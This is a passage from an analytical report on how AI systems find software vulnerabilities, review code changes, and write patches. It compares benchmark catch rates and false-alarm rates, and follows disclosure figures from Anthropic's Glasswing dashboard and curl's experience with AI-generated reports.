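The three middle figures are approximate because Mozilla says only that 111 bugs fell into three roughly equal groups. By these figures, its AI system found just over 80% of the bugs fixed that month. Throughout 2025, Mozilla had fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month by all methods.

Mozilla's engineers give a flaw a high rating when they see certain signs, such as a memory error reported by AddressSanitizer, and assume that somebody could exploit it with enough effort. They don't need a working attack to give that rating, because they prefer to use their time to fix more flaws. The 180 flaws are therefore severe by Mozilla's standard, but an unknown number would be useful to an attacker.

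### Microsoft's search of Windows

Microsoft's work on Windows, which isn't open source, helps answer the objection that models in the other results may have seen the code or its flaws before. Microsoft's search system, codenamed MDASH, uses more than 100 specialised agents and several models. One group of agents proposes flaws, and a second group debates whether an attacker could reach and use each one. Other agents merge duplicates and try to trigger the flaws in a running program. If one model reports a possible flaw and another fails to refute it, the system treats the report as more credible.

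Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (May 2026) credited MDASH with helping its researchers find 16 flaws in Windows networking and login software, four of which it rated critical. One of the critical flaws involved six source files. Some code copied a record without copying the data the record pointed to, so two parts of the program shared the same memory and each released it. Nearby code handled the same situation correctly, and comparing the two gave the best evidence of the flaw. This kind of comparison is hard for a tool that examines one file at a time.

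Microsoft also tested MDASH on a sample program that the company uses in job interviews. The system found all 21 planted flaws and raised no false alarms. The program has never been published, so it was very unlikely to be in the models' training data, but its flaws are presumably easier to find than those in the Windows kernel.

In a harder test on old versions of two Windows components, MDASH rediscovered 27 of 28 known flaws in one and all 7 in the other. But Microsoft had built MDASH's agents by studying past vulnerabilities and their patches. If that material included any of these 35 flaws, the test partly measured memory. The test also couldn't include flaws that nobody had found, and Microsoft warns that MDASH may not find future flaws at the same rate.

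Microsoft's monthly update for July 2026 covered 622 vulnerabilities, up from the previous record of 206, set in June. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) treats the rise as a sign of what AI discovery may bring, but doesn't break down the 622 by how they were found, so they can't all be credited to MDASH or to AI.

### Flaws that people would have found anyway

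Finding a flaw with AI today helps users less if a person would have found it next month. Mozilla removes duplicates of known bugs, so its 271 bugs were new to it, but that doesn't show how long they would have stayed undiscovered. The DARPA final had one clear case of overlap, in which the maintainers of systemd, a component of most Linux systems, independently found and patched one of the 18 real flaws while the competitors were finding it too.

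Some of the flaws, however, are old. If people and fuzzers have searched a program for 16 years without noticing a mistake, they probably weren't about to find it soon. But the companies choose which flaws to describe, and old flaws make better stories than recent ones. The ages of all the flaws in the Firefox 150 batch would be much more informative.

For Firefox, the answer depends on how many flaws the browser contained before the AI search. People and older tools led to about 25 fixes a month in 2025, or 300 a year. At that rate, they would have needed about a year to find 300 flaws and about nine years to find 2,710, the total in the earlier example. AI therefore brought the 271 fixes forward by several months on average if the browser contained 300 flaws, and by several years if it contained 2,710. Both estimates are probably too low for old flaws, because some of the 25 monthly fixes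 must have been for mistakes in new code.

April's figures suggest that the larger number is closer to the truth. Outside reports and Mozilla's older methods led to about 78 fixes that month, three times the usual monthly total from all sources, even though the AI system was searching the same browser. If few flaws had been left, the other searchers should have started finding fewer. However, some of the outsiders were probably using AI too.

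Another AI company would also have found some of these flaws before long. OpenAI later found 81 more in Firefox, so Anthropic's model isn't the only one that can find them. This affects which company deserves the credit, but not how a world with AI compares to one without it. The people who would have found these flaws without AI may also have kept looking for others, since Mosk found that outside researchers reported more flaws in other vendors' products after Glasswing began.

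### Which software gets searched

The published searches cover a narrow range of software. Google's AI-written fuzz targets were for C and C++, and Anthropic's main searches concentrated on memory errors in those languages. DARPA's final added Java and a wider range of mistakes, including ones that let an attacker read files outside a permitted folder or run commands. Very little of this work has involved JavaScript or Python, which people use to build many new web applications.

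Carlini and colleagues have good reasons for their choice. Operating systems and browsers are mostly written in C and C++, and people have searched them so thoroughly that finding any remaining flaw is a serious test of a model. Also, no tool detects missing permission checks the way AddressSanitizer detects memory errors, because a program's behaviour alone doesn't show what its designers intended.

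Models can still find such mistakes, including the Supabase passkey flaw, although nobody had reproduced that attack. Michael Brown of Trail of Bits told Cybersecurity Dive that AI handles context better, which is extending what automated tools can do. The article describes AI as particularly useful for finding logic mistakes that older tools wouldn't flag. Neither Brown nor the article gives a count of the flaws found or a rate of false reports. Trail of Bits had to build a separate system for medical devices because their software usually comes as machine code, which is much harder for models to read than source code.

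Famous projects also get more of the money and attention. DARPA gave extra prizes for work on critical software, and Theori has since searched databases such as Postgres and MariaDB for flaws. Theori has signed agreements with fewer than five critical infrastructure organisations, partly because some such organisations think their own security staff are sufficient. Their products may still benefit when someone fixes an open-source library they contain.

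These searches rarely cover recent AI-written applications, such as a small shop's booking system. The best-known exception is OpenClaw, which depthfirst's AI system and many human researchers searched for flaws once it became popular. Theori's scan of 28 AI-built applications found many flaws, but Theori had commissioned the applications for the test, so fixing them would have protected nobody. AI-written code does get searched when it enters a project like Firefox, and more of it will be searched if Mozilla scans new changes as it plans to.

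The flaws that AI removes are therefore mostly different from the ones it seems to add. Most of those it removes are old memory errors in widely used C and C++ programs. If Theori's and Apiiro's results are typical, it also adds many access-control gaps to new applications. One of Mozilla's fixes protects far more people than a fix in a booking system would, but it doesn't stop a stranger from reading customers' bookings.

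Searching one small application wouldn't be very expensive. The OpenBSD search averaged less than $20 a run, so one run on each of 50 important files would cost under $1,000. Doing this for all 318,745 public projects that had Replit's configuration file in late 2024 would cost up to $319 million, and many of those projects are probably abandoned or were never online. A hobbyist may not want to spend $1,000 on a program that took a weekend to make, and would still have to work out which reports were right.

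## AI code review before release

A flaw caught and fixed before release never reaches production, so users have no fix to install. A small correction during review of the commit that made MyTube's passkey registration public could have protected every copy. In the earlier formula for flaw density, review lowers *m*, the share of mistakes that reviewers and scanners miss. If a new tool catches 60% of the flaws that people would otherwise release, and developers fix them, the inflow of new flaws falls by 60%.

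### When the check happens

AI-written code can be checked before the model delivers it. According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality* (2025), the agent scans its new code with the static-analysis tool CodeQL, checks added libraries against a database of known flaws, and searches for passwords and keys. It tries to fix any problems before it finishes the pull request. *SecReason* (2026) proposes checking even earlier, while the model is reasoning. Models often draft insecure code early in their reasoning, so a warning then lets them repair it before anyone receives it.

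Most AI security reviewers run later, when a developer proposes a change. OpenAI offers Codex Security for this, Anthropic has a security review for Claude Code, and GitHub (2026) has added a `/security-review` command to its Copilot app.

Scheduled scans of a whole project can find flaws that earlier checks missed. But an online service may deploy merged code within hours, so a weekly scan would mostly find flaws that attackers could already reach. Fixing those flaws increases the number of vulnerabilities removed from released code but doesn't reduce the number that enter it.

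### What the reviewer receives and reports

In *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026) describe the AI reviewer that their employer, Airbnb, runs on real pull requests. The reviewer receives the proposed change and has up to 60 rounds to open other files, list folders and search for file names. Each finding gives the file and lines, a description, a severity rating and a suggested fix. The reviewer's instructions are to drop findings below 0.7 confidence and to miss a theoretical problem rather than report a doubtful one.

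OpenAI's *Codex Security* also works from a threat model, a description of how someone might attack the project. It tries to confirm likely flaws in an isolated environment before reporting them. For a single change, it reads every changed source file and the code that directly supports it, according to OpenAI's *Review code changes for security*.

### How many real flaws the reviewers catch

*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced SecPRBench, an independent test of AI reviewers. It covers 265 known flaws in nine large C, C++ and Rust projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL, with most flaws traced to the changes that introduced them. The researchers confirmed most cases by running the same attack on the code before the change, after it and after the repair, expecting only the version with the flaw to fail. The AI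 reviewers received the change, its commit message and the surrounding code, with no hint about the flaw. A finding counted only if it explained the flaw's actual cause.

| Reviewer | Flaws caught | Reviews with no findings | Estimated cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% | 5 | $3.20 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 76.2% | 14 | $0.60 |
| GLM 5.3 | 74.7% | 1 | $4.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | 6 | $0.44 |
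| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.2% | 8 | $0.83 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.8% | 41 | $0.74 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 55.5% | 42 | $0.02 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex Security | 47.5% | 72 | $3.74 |
| MiniMax M3 | 32.5% | 53 | $3.33 |

The differences among the top four are not statistically significant. Claude Opus 5.5 also judged the answers, but another Claude model, used as a second judge, agreed with 96.9% of its verdicts. At 44 pull requests a month, the average at the company He and colleagues studied, Opus 5.5's reviews would cost about $20 per developer.

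Codex Security caught fewer flaws than the same model without it, mainly because it more often reported nothing. Yang and colleagues ran it as a static scan, so the result doesn't cover its ability to test suspected flaws on a running program. Defending Code, Anthropic's published reference design for a security review system, raised Opus 5.5's catch rate by 7.7 percentage points, at about ten times the typical cost.

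In 68% of the misses, the reviewer flagged a file that contained the flaw but gave the wrong explanation. For example, a nine-line change to curl left a request pointing at memory that the program would later release. Four models called this a memory leak, and the three GPT models called it a logic bug. A developer who fixed the supposed leak could have left the real flaw in place.

On average, the models caught 73% of memory-safety flaws but only 52% of logic errors. The lower rate for logic errors matters because AI-written applications seem to have many access-control gaps, which are a kind of logic error. SecPRBench also contains no ordinary web applications, so detection rates may differ for them.

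Airbnb's test is closer to that kind of software. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri collected 40 code changes that had introduced flaws later confirmed by outside researchers' reports, penetration tests or the company's own engineers. Permission flaws were especially common in the company's records. GPT-5.5 caught 52% of the flaws in the test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 32% and Claude Opus 4.7 18%. With so few cases, only the gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 is statistically clear.

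Opus 4.7 often did little checking, and in 12 of the 40 reviews it opened no files, mostly when the change was small, such as a new setting or a one-line edit. Sonnet 4.6 checked more but sometimes failed to recognize that the code it had examined was vulnerable. In one case it described code that bypassed a permission check as an unconventional approach. GPT-5.5 reviewed the same code and found that anyone could use it to trigger a privileged operation without logging in.

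The models did better when Airbnb had them audit code that already contained the flaw. Across 49 such cases, Sonnet 4.6 caught 71%, GPT-5.5 61% and Opus 4.7 37%. The instructions for this task required a much fuller search, which suggests that the models failed to report some flaws in proposed changes because of their instructions rather than a lack of ability. The models also started from a list of files to audit, so they would probably catch less when scanning a whole project.

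Both benchmarks include only flaws that got past the projects' review at the time, so their catch rates roughly measure what AI review would add. That is the right quantity for estimating inflow. However, the benchmarks also include only flaws that somebody later found, and AI reviewers may do worse on flaws that nobody has found yet.

### False alarms

Neither benchmark measures false alarms, because a finding that matches no known flaw may still be real. In *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on 50 changes that did not contain the target flaw. Their tool, PRGuard, wrongly blocked five of these (10%) with GPT-5.5 and four (8%) with DeepSeek v4-pro. Of 63 flawed changes, it blocked and correctly explained 41 with GPT-5.5 and 44 with DeepSeek v4-pro.

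Each of the 50 changes contained a complete fix for a security flaw, so the reviewers saw unusually sensitive code. The false-alarm rate may be lower on everyday changes. Most of the flawed changes were artificial, made by undoing or withholding part of a real fix, and may be easier to catch than natural mistakes.

Chen and colleagues also tested CodeRabbit, a commercial AI reviewer. It blocked 24 of 31 flawed changes but identified the real flaw in only 16. Of the 14 changes whose flaw was a missing check, it blocked nine and identified the flaw in three. It blocked none of the six harmless changes it received.

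The vendors describe their tools more favourably. GitHub says its command returns "high-confidence" findings, and OpenAI says validation helps reduce false positives. Neither description includes a rate that could be compared with these test results.

### When flawed changes are rare

Most changes contain no security flaw, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false warnings than real ones. For *N* changes, let *r* be the share that are flawed, *c* the catch rate and *a* the false-alarm rate. Then

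flaws released = *N* × *r* × (1 − *c*),

warnings to read = *N* × [*r* × *c* + (1 − *r*) × *a*].

Suppose a company makes 10,000 changes a year and 1% of them would introduce an exploitable flaw. The first column below uses PRGuard's rates with DeepSeek, and the second describes a hypothetical reviewer that reports less.

| | Catches 70%, 8% false alarms | Catches 50%, 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
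| Flaws released | 30 | 50 |
| Real warnings | 70 | 50 |
| False warnings | 792 | 99 |
| Share of warnings that are real | 8% | 34% |
| Reading time at 20 minutes each | 287 hours | 50 hours |

The more sensitive reviewer stops 20 more flaws, but each additional flaw takes about 12 extra hours of reading. That time may be worthwhile for a payment system but not for a video player. People who see eleven false warnings for every real one may also start dismissing warnings. If they dismiss 30% of the sensitive reviewer's real warnings and none of the other's, the sensitive reviewer prevents 49 flaws and the other prevents 50.

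If AI triples the number of changes, the sensitive reviewer lets through 90 flaws a year, slightly fewer than the 100 the company released before it had either kind of tool. Somebody also has to read about 2,600 warnings, which takes roughly half a year of full-time work.

When code is worse, a larger share of an AI reviewer's warnings are real. If 4% of the changes were flawed, 27% of the sensitive reviewer's warnings would be real instead of 8%. Careless vibe-coded projects could therefore benefit the most, if their developers ran the tool and acted on its findings.

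### Reviewing one's own mistakes

Models can often recognise vulnerabilities in code they wrote earlier. Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, asked five models to review their own flawed code for vulnerabilities, and the models identified 70 of the 89 samples as vulnerable. GPT-4o had the lowest rate, at 12 of 18, and Mistral Large identified all 17 of its own. These results contradict the claim that a model can never recognise its own mistakes. But all of the samples were flawed, so a model that called everything vulnerable would have scored 100%. The models tested are also old by now.

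*Articulate but Wrong* (2026) tested how well models review their own translations of programs from Python 2 to Python 3. Dividing 5 by 2 gives 2 in Python 2 and 2.5 in Python 3, so a translated program can run normally but give wrong answers. The models caught about 68% of such errors in their own work, with rates ranging from 0% for one model to 100% for the model that made the most errors. Some models correctly explained the difference between the two versions but then said that the program's behaviour hadn't changed.

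Like Ghanem, *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) questions whether a model can independently check code written by a model from its own family. Using different models helps, up to a point. In SecPRBench, the best model caught 78% of the flaws, the three leading models together caught about 90%, and all eight caught 91%. If the models' misses had been independent, there would have been about a 5% chance that all eight would miss at least one of the 265 flaws. All eight missed the same 23. As in Ron and colleagues' experiment, these shared misses may be due to hard cases rather than similar training.

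*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) found much less benefit from a second model. Ten models reviewed correct and incorrect implementations of the same requests. Seven accepted 77–95% of the incorrect implementations, and the other three rejected 41–58% of the correct ones. No model's rejection rate was more than 15 percentage points higher for incorrect implementations than for correct ones. These were functional errors, but missing permission checks can raise a similar problem, because any model may be unable to tell that a check is missing if it hasn't been told who should have access.

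Conventional scanners work differently from models, but they often miss the same kinds of flaw. Chen and colleagues tested CodeRabbit on 31 flawed changes. CodeQL's standard security rules applied to 21 of these and found none of the target flaws. Blain and Noiseux report that six scanners together missed 88 of 90 flaws that the pair had proved mathematically. In many of these, a program requests memory for *n* items, and a huge *n* makes the calculated size wrap round to a small number. The proof shows that such an *n* exists, but not that an attacker could supply it, so the scanners may have been correct not to flag some of these cases. Blain and Noiseux founded the company that makes the analyser that found the flaws.

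Static analysers are more dependable than AI reviewers on familiar patterns. *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (Amro and Alalfi, 2025) found that Copilot's reviewer missed textbook cases of SQL injection that static analysers routinely catch. The reviewer checked 1,011 files of WebGoat, a training application with deliberate flaws, and made one comment, about a spelling mistake. The tool was still in preview, and submitting the whole application as a single change may have been an unfair test.

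There is some evidence for combining AI review with security scanners. In *Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026), Claude models wrote short Python programs, reviewed them and repaired the problems they found. This reduced scanner findings by 42%, or by 57% when the model making the repairs also saw results from the scanners CodeQL and Bandit. However, the same two scanners measured the outcome, so part of the extra reduction may only show that the model acted on their results. Between 15% and 22% of the repairs introduced a new type of finding.

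Czarniak (2026), in *Demystifying AI Exploits*, recommends running scanners routinely and saving intensive AI audits for important components where a test can clearly confirm a flaw, such as by causing a crash. He works for Mandiant, which sells security consulting. His advice would limit doubtful warnings but direct AI audits away from many access-control mistakes, since a crash can't confirm them.

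### Who runs the checks

AI review is common, but there is little data on how often people use it for security. Chen and colleagues cite more than 300,000 installations of CodeRabbit, according to GitHub's marketplace, and more than 17,000 customers, according to CodeRabbit itself. An installation may cover one abandoned project or thousands of active ones. At the company He and colleagues studied, automated review covered 84% of pull requests, but general review may rarely address security. In *SeRe* (2026), only about 4% of code review comments were about security.

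No survey seems to cover whether the people who read the least of their code also run no checks. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) assumes that someone without expertise who generates code with a language model will probably review it with one too, but doesn't test this. The assumption may be wrong, because many AI review tools run only when somebody opens a pull request, and a person working alone can commit code directly. Others run only on request, and someone who doesn't know that a program needs permission checks may never think to request a review.

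Checks built into the coding tool avoid this problem because the user doesn't have to choose them. GitHub's checks on its coding agent's work come with all paid Copilot plans and need no extra configuration. Similar defaults in tools for non-programmers could reduce the number of new vulnerabilities from small applications, even if their owners never read the code. But the agent would also have to fix the flaws by itself, and OpenAI's *Codex Security plugin* tells users to review every proposed patch before merging it.

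## From a reported flaw to an installed fix

A flaw that gets past review and into a release stays in use until someone confirms it and reports it to the maintainers, the maintainers write, check and release a patch, and users install the new version. Some findings are delayed or dropped at each stage.

### How many of Glasswing's findings led to patches

On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) tracks the flaws that Mythos Preview and its other models find in open-source software. The dashboard covers Anthropic's own searches, so it leaves out most of what Project Glasswing's member companies found in their own products. These are the totals for 2 November 2026:

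| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates, before any human check | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after this review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without it | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched in a released version | 629 |

Maintainers had received 5,087 reports and released patches for about 12% of them. Those patches cover fewer than 2% of all candidates, but that figure is a poor measure of how maintainers respond, because they have never seen most of the candidates.

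Anthropic says human review limits the pace. Six outside firms try to reproduce each problem, judge its severity and write a report for the maintainers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that on 8 October, Anthropic said it had found more than 29,000 candidate flaws and manually reviewed about 6,000. By 2 November it had almost 9,000 more candidates, but the firms had reviewed only a few hundred more.

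Confirmed findings can also wait to be reported. The firms had confirmed 6,009, but maintainers had received only 1,862 of these. Some of the others are probably duplicates or already have a fix, though Anthropic says it has many confirmed bugs that it hasn't had the capacity to report. Meanwhile, someone else may find the same flaw. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 18 findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

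Anthropic now skips the outside review for maintainers who ask to receive everything. This gets reports out faster but leaves maintainers to check them. Infosecurity Magazine put the number of unverified reports at nearly 5,000 in October, compared with 3,225 in November. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that many reported findings duplicated the company's other findings and that it stopped counting them, which probably accounts for the drop. Some maintainers therefore presumably received the same bug more than once.

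The share of reports with a patch has risen since the spring. On 22 May, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) listed 1,596 reports and 97 patches, or 6%. Since then, 3,491 reports and 532 patches have been added, so reports are still arriving more than six times as fast as patches.

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were less than 90 days old, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and many maintainers were overloaded. The first reason explains much less now, because all 1,596 reports from May are more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those reports, they would cover only 39% of them. The true share could be somewhat higher if many of the reports were duplicates.

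Anthropic also said in May that high- and critical-severity flaws take two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only the flaws that maintainers had already patched, which was 75 of the 530 serious ones they had received at the time. If so, it is too low, because it leaves out the 455 that were still unpatched.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much bleaker account. It reports only 217 fixes, 15 more than in September. Both counts come from Anthropic's public ledger, which lists findings individually. But the dashboard's total rose from 421 to 629 over roughly the same period, so maintainers clearly didn't stop releasing patches. VulnCheck has also found 442 CVEs attributable to Anthropic, which further suggests that the ledger omits many fixes. Garrity, who wrote both of VulnCheck's analyses, is right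 that the dashboard and the ledger don't agree, and Anthropic would make its figures much easier to trust by reconciling them.

### What a confirmed finding is

The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. Anthropic's definition of a confirmed finding includes bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that the maintainers probably won't fix, for example because the program rarely runs the affected code. VulnCheck doubts the rate because it rose from 90.8% while duplicates were increasing. But duplicates don't necessarily lower the rate, since a repeated report can still describe a real bug. The rate is good evidence that the model seldom reports bugs that don't exist, though it doesn't measure how many separate, exploitable flaws the model has found.

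The model also tends to overrate severity. Of 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical by May, reviewers confirmed 90.6% as real but only 62.4% as high or critical. Garrity looked at findings in the public ledger that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, and found that Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severe. Findings that reach the public ledger may not be typical. But if maintainers treated every report as urgent because of its rating, they would often put a minor flaw ahead of a serious one.

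### The load on maintainers

Daniel Stenberg's curl project had paid for valid vulnerability reports through HackerOne since April 2019, but it ended the payments on 31 January 2026. By then, only around 5% of reports led to a confirmed flaw. *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026) calls the decision "an attempt to reduce the terror reporting". In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project said that rewards gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith".

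Stenberg writes on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, that worthless AI reports were no longer a problem after March 2026, when curl returned to HackerOne. The share of reports confirmed as real flaws recovered to 15–16%. Reports arrived about twice as often as in 2025 and were about three times as likely to be right, so curl had roughly six times as many confirmed flaws to repair. Better reports therefore added to the maintainers' work, because they can close a false report but have to write a patch, a test and an advisory for a real flaw.

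By the autumn, every vulnerability report curl received involved AI to some extent, according to Stenberg's later posts on daniel.haxx.se. He complains that the reports are repetitive and run to hundreds of lines, but says they usually include a working demonstration, which used to be one of the hardest parts of a report to produce.

In July 2026 the maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month to rest and work on other things. Stenberg thinks this was possibly their best decision in a long while. He doesn't yet know whether attackers gained anything from it, though he would be surprised if they had. Some other security teams he belongs to took no break, and he saw little sign of their reports slowing.

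The break didn't solve the problem, and on 26 October curl began handling low- and medium-severity flaws in public. More people can now help assess reports and check patches, and companies that distribute curl can follow the fixes earlier. But attackers can read the reports too. Curl normally publishes a release every eight weeks, so a minor flaw reported just after a release could be public for almost two months before users can install an official version with the fix. Stenberg calls this unfortunate but sees no way to avoid it. More than 90% of the reports curl has received in the last few years were below high severity, so the policy covers most reports.

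Ten days later, curl received 45 vulnerability reports at once from Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches projects whose maintainers sign up for it. Stenberg and his colleagues reached these verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last report described the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have introduced the flaw it warned about. But 41 of the 45 reports, or 91%, described something worth fixing. Garrity wrote his analysis when curl had published only 34 of the reports, and he took curl's rejection of 19 of them as evidence against Anthropic's true-positive rate. The final verdicts better support a different criticism, that too many of the bugs were called vulnerabilities. Curl had also recently raised its standard for a low-severity vulnerability, so it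 might have confirmed more of them a year earlier.

Eleven of the 41 problems were still open when Stenberg wrote about them. No user had ever run into most of them, and he is considering whether curl should stay in the programme if its findings remain this minor. The bugs are real, but someone with limited time may reduce risk more by working on something else.

OpenClaw has had to deal with even more published flaws. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) counted 629 GitHub-reviewed advisories for it in 2026 up to 23 September, more than two a day. Most projects get much less attention from security researchers and probably far fewer advisories.

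Money could pay for some of this work. The Atlantic Council reports that seven organisations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, provided $12.5 million in grants in March 2026 to help open-source maintainers assess and repair flaws. Anthropic alone offered up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview for finding and fixing flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* says the company will gradually shift its support from finding vulnerabilities to disclosing them, fixing them and getting patches installed.

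Companies that repair their own code seem to be much faster. Anthropic reports that in the three weeks after it released Claude Security, a scanning product it sells to businesses, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic says these customers were faster because they didn't have to coordinate with volunteers. It doesn't say how severe the flaws were or whether the patches had reached production.

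### Patches written by AI

AI may be able to help if people can't write patches fast enough. Google's CodeMender and GitHub's Copilot Autofix propose repairs for developers to review, and many AI-written vulnerability reports now come with a suggested patch. Some of the patches OSS Scanner suggested for curl were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to analyse the report and write the fix. Stenberg still asks researchers to include a patch, because even an imperfect one helps maintainers understand the problem.

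A repair can also add flaws. In Surikov's experiment, 15–22% of AI repairs introduced a new type of scanner finding, though about 70% of those repairs added only one. Four Claude models each did 26 short Python tasks, covering nine weakness categories, ten times under each of two conditions.

When the models also saw the scanners' results, the average fell from 1.34 findings per program to 0.58. But the 1,040 repairs also introduced 278 new findings, or 0.27 per program. If the paper counts these in the same way as the findings left after repair, nearly half of those left came from the repairs themselves.

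Claude Opus 4.8 had the least room to improve because its first drafts had the fewest findings, at 0.82 per program. When it repaired them without seeing the scanners' results, it removed about 33 findings per 100 programs and added about 26. More than half of its drafts had no findings, so changing them could only add some, but the model could still change them during the repair stage. A tool that left such code alone would probably do better.

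These results are only indirect evidence about patches for released software. The models were revising programs they had just written, while a patch usually changes a few lines in a much larger project that has its own tests. The new findings were also unconfirmed scanner warnings.

### Why a patch can pass the tests and leave the cause

Suppose an online shop lets any logged-in customer open any other customer's order by changing the order number in the web address. A researcher demonstrates this by opening a stranger's order. An AI tool then adds the check in the first function below, and the patched code looks like this:

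```python
def show_order(user, order_id):
    order = load_order(order_id)
    if order.customer != user:
        return "Not found"
    return order.as_page()

def download_invoice(user, order_id):
    order = load_order(order_id)
    return order.as_pdf()
```

The researcher's demonstration no longer works. The shop's existing tests still pass, because in those tests customers only open their own orders. But anyone can still download a stranger's invoice, with the same name and address on it. The underlying mistake is that `load_order` returns any order without checking who requested it. A check there would have protected both functions.

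Tests usually can't reveal that a patch has left a second route to the flaw open, because they cover only what the program should do and the one attack in the report. To find that route, somebody has to ask where else the code relies on the same assumption. This is probably one reason far fewer of the AI patches in Zhang and colleagues' experiment passed review than passed the automatic checks. It probably also helps explain why some of the AI repairs that Heldt and colleagues tested stopped one exploit but not another. Judging Copilot Autofix by whether a static-analysis warning disappears has a similar weakness, since a small change can silence the warning without making the program safer.

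Some repairs deal with a whole class of mistakes. CodeMender's annotations in libwebp, for example, also protect code in which nobody has found a flaw. The curl project is making a comparable repair for a kind of mistake that led to one of its worst flaws in years. Under rare conditions, curl kept a pointer to a transfer's memory after releasing that memory, and a malicious server could use this to run its own code on the machine of somebody uploading a file. Clearing that one pointer would have stopped the attack, but over several years the project has been replacing such pointers with identification numbers that curl looks up when needed. Stenberg says this is slightly slower but more forgiving of mistakes elsewhere in the code.

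An incomplete patch can temporarily be worse than no patch, because attackers can learn from it where to look. Whenever the curl project announces fixes, researchers immediately use AI tools to search for similar mistakes and for gaps in the repairs. Their reports help curl's users, but attackers can run the same searches.

### Coding agents in published security fixes

Coding agents already take part in security fixes. Segal and colleagues collected the 35,774 advisories that GitHub had reviewed by 23 September 2026 and searched the linked commits for traces of agents. They found 448 advisories with direct signs of an agent. Claude appeared most often, followed by Copilot and Cursor. Another 21 advisories belonged to projects that contained only an agent's settings or instructions, which doesn't show that an agent worked on the fix.

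The 448 are probably an undercount, since many tools leave no trace. Even a direct credit doesn't show how much of the patch the agent wrote or whether the patch was correct. Of the 469 advisories in both groups, 249 concerned high- or critical-severity flaws, so developers evidently don't use agents only for trivial repairs.

The study also measured how long GitHub took to review each advisory after its first publication. This delay matters to users because GitHub uses reviewed advisories to automatically alert projects with a vulnerable component. Reviews took an average of 21.95 days for advisories linked to agents and 19.45 days for others from the same months. The 2.5-day difference could easily be due to chance.

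Agent-linked advisories appear to have been reviewed 13 days faster than advisories from July 2022 to August 2025, which took an average of 35.23 days. More than half of this difference comes from how the advisories reached GitHub. GitHub reviews advisories sooner when they start on the project's own GitHub page, as about 82% of the agent-linked ones did, compared with 44% of the older ones. The rest of the difference probably reflects faster reviewing in general, since agent-linked advisories showed no clear speed advantage over others from the same months.

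None of this measures whether agents help people write patches faster, because the timing starts when somebody publishes the flaw, and by then the maintainers have often finished the patch. To measure that, researchers would need to know when the maintainers first received each report.

### Releasing and installing the fix

Even an urgent fix takes time to release. Curl's team received the report about the leftover pointer on 15 September and confirmed it within hours. They made an early release for the fix, but it still came out on 14 October, 29 days after the report. They could have released it sooner, but they didn't want to rush and introduce new mistakes.

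A new release of curl doesn't by itself protect most of the people who depend on it, because many of them use curl as a component of another product. Linux distributors have to package the new version, product makers have to build it into their updates, and the products' owners have to install those updates. The curl project alerts Linux distributors and its paying customers before it publishes a serious flaw, so they can start preparing earlier. But if packaging, building and installing each take a month, the owner of a device gets the fix about three months after curl's release.

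Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices. An attacker could have used the flaw to forge the certificate that proves a website's identity, and so run a convincing fake of a bank's site. The maintainers have fixed it, and Anthropic counts it as patched, but the dashboard doesn't track how many devices have installed the new version. Anthropic warns that a released patch may not be widely installed.

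The best figures on installation time are still Moody's medians of 107 days for an ordinary flaw and 87 days for one under known attack. Anthropic's policy is to publish the details of a flaw about 45 days after a patch becomes available. If the repair times in Moody's data are also measured from about when the patch becomes available, more than half of the repairs will still be unfinished when attackers can read how the flaw works. Small operators may be slower, and some devices cannot be patched at all.

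Finding more flaws doesn't necessarily mean users have to install more updates. Anthropic says one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual. A customer could install them all together, as Firefox users did with Firefox 150. But a larger update changes more code, so a company that tests updates before installing them may take longer to test each one.

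Faster discovery can raise risk during this delay, because many more attackers know about a flaw after its publication than before. Suppose attackers have a 1% chance each year of finding a hidden flaw and using it against a particular company. If nobody else finds the flaw for five years, the company's risk over that period is about 5%. Now suppose a researcher reports the flaw, the maintainers publish a patch, and the yearly chance of an attack rises to 20% until the company installs it. If installation takes 107 days, the risk is about 6%, slightly higher than if the researcher had never found the flaw. If installation takes half that time, the risk is about 3%. For a device that never gets the patch, the risk is about 67% over five years.

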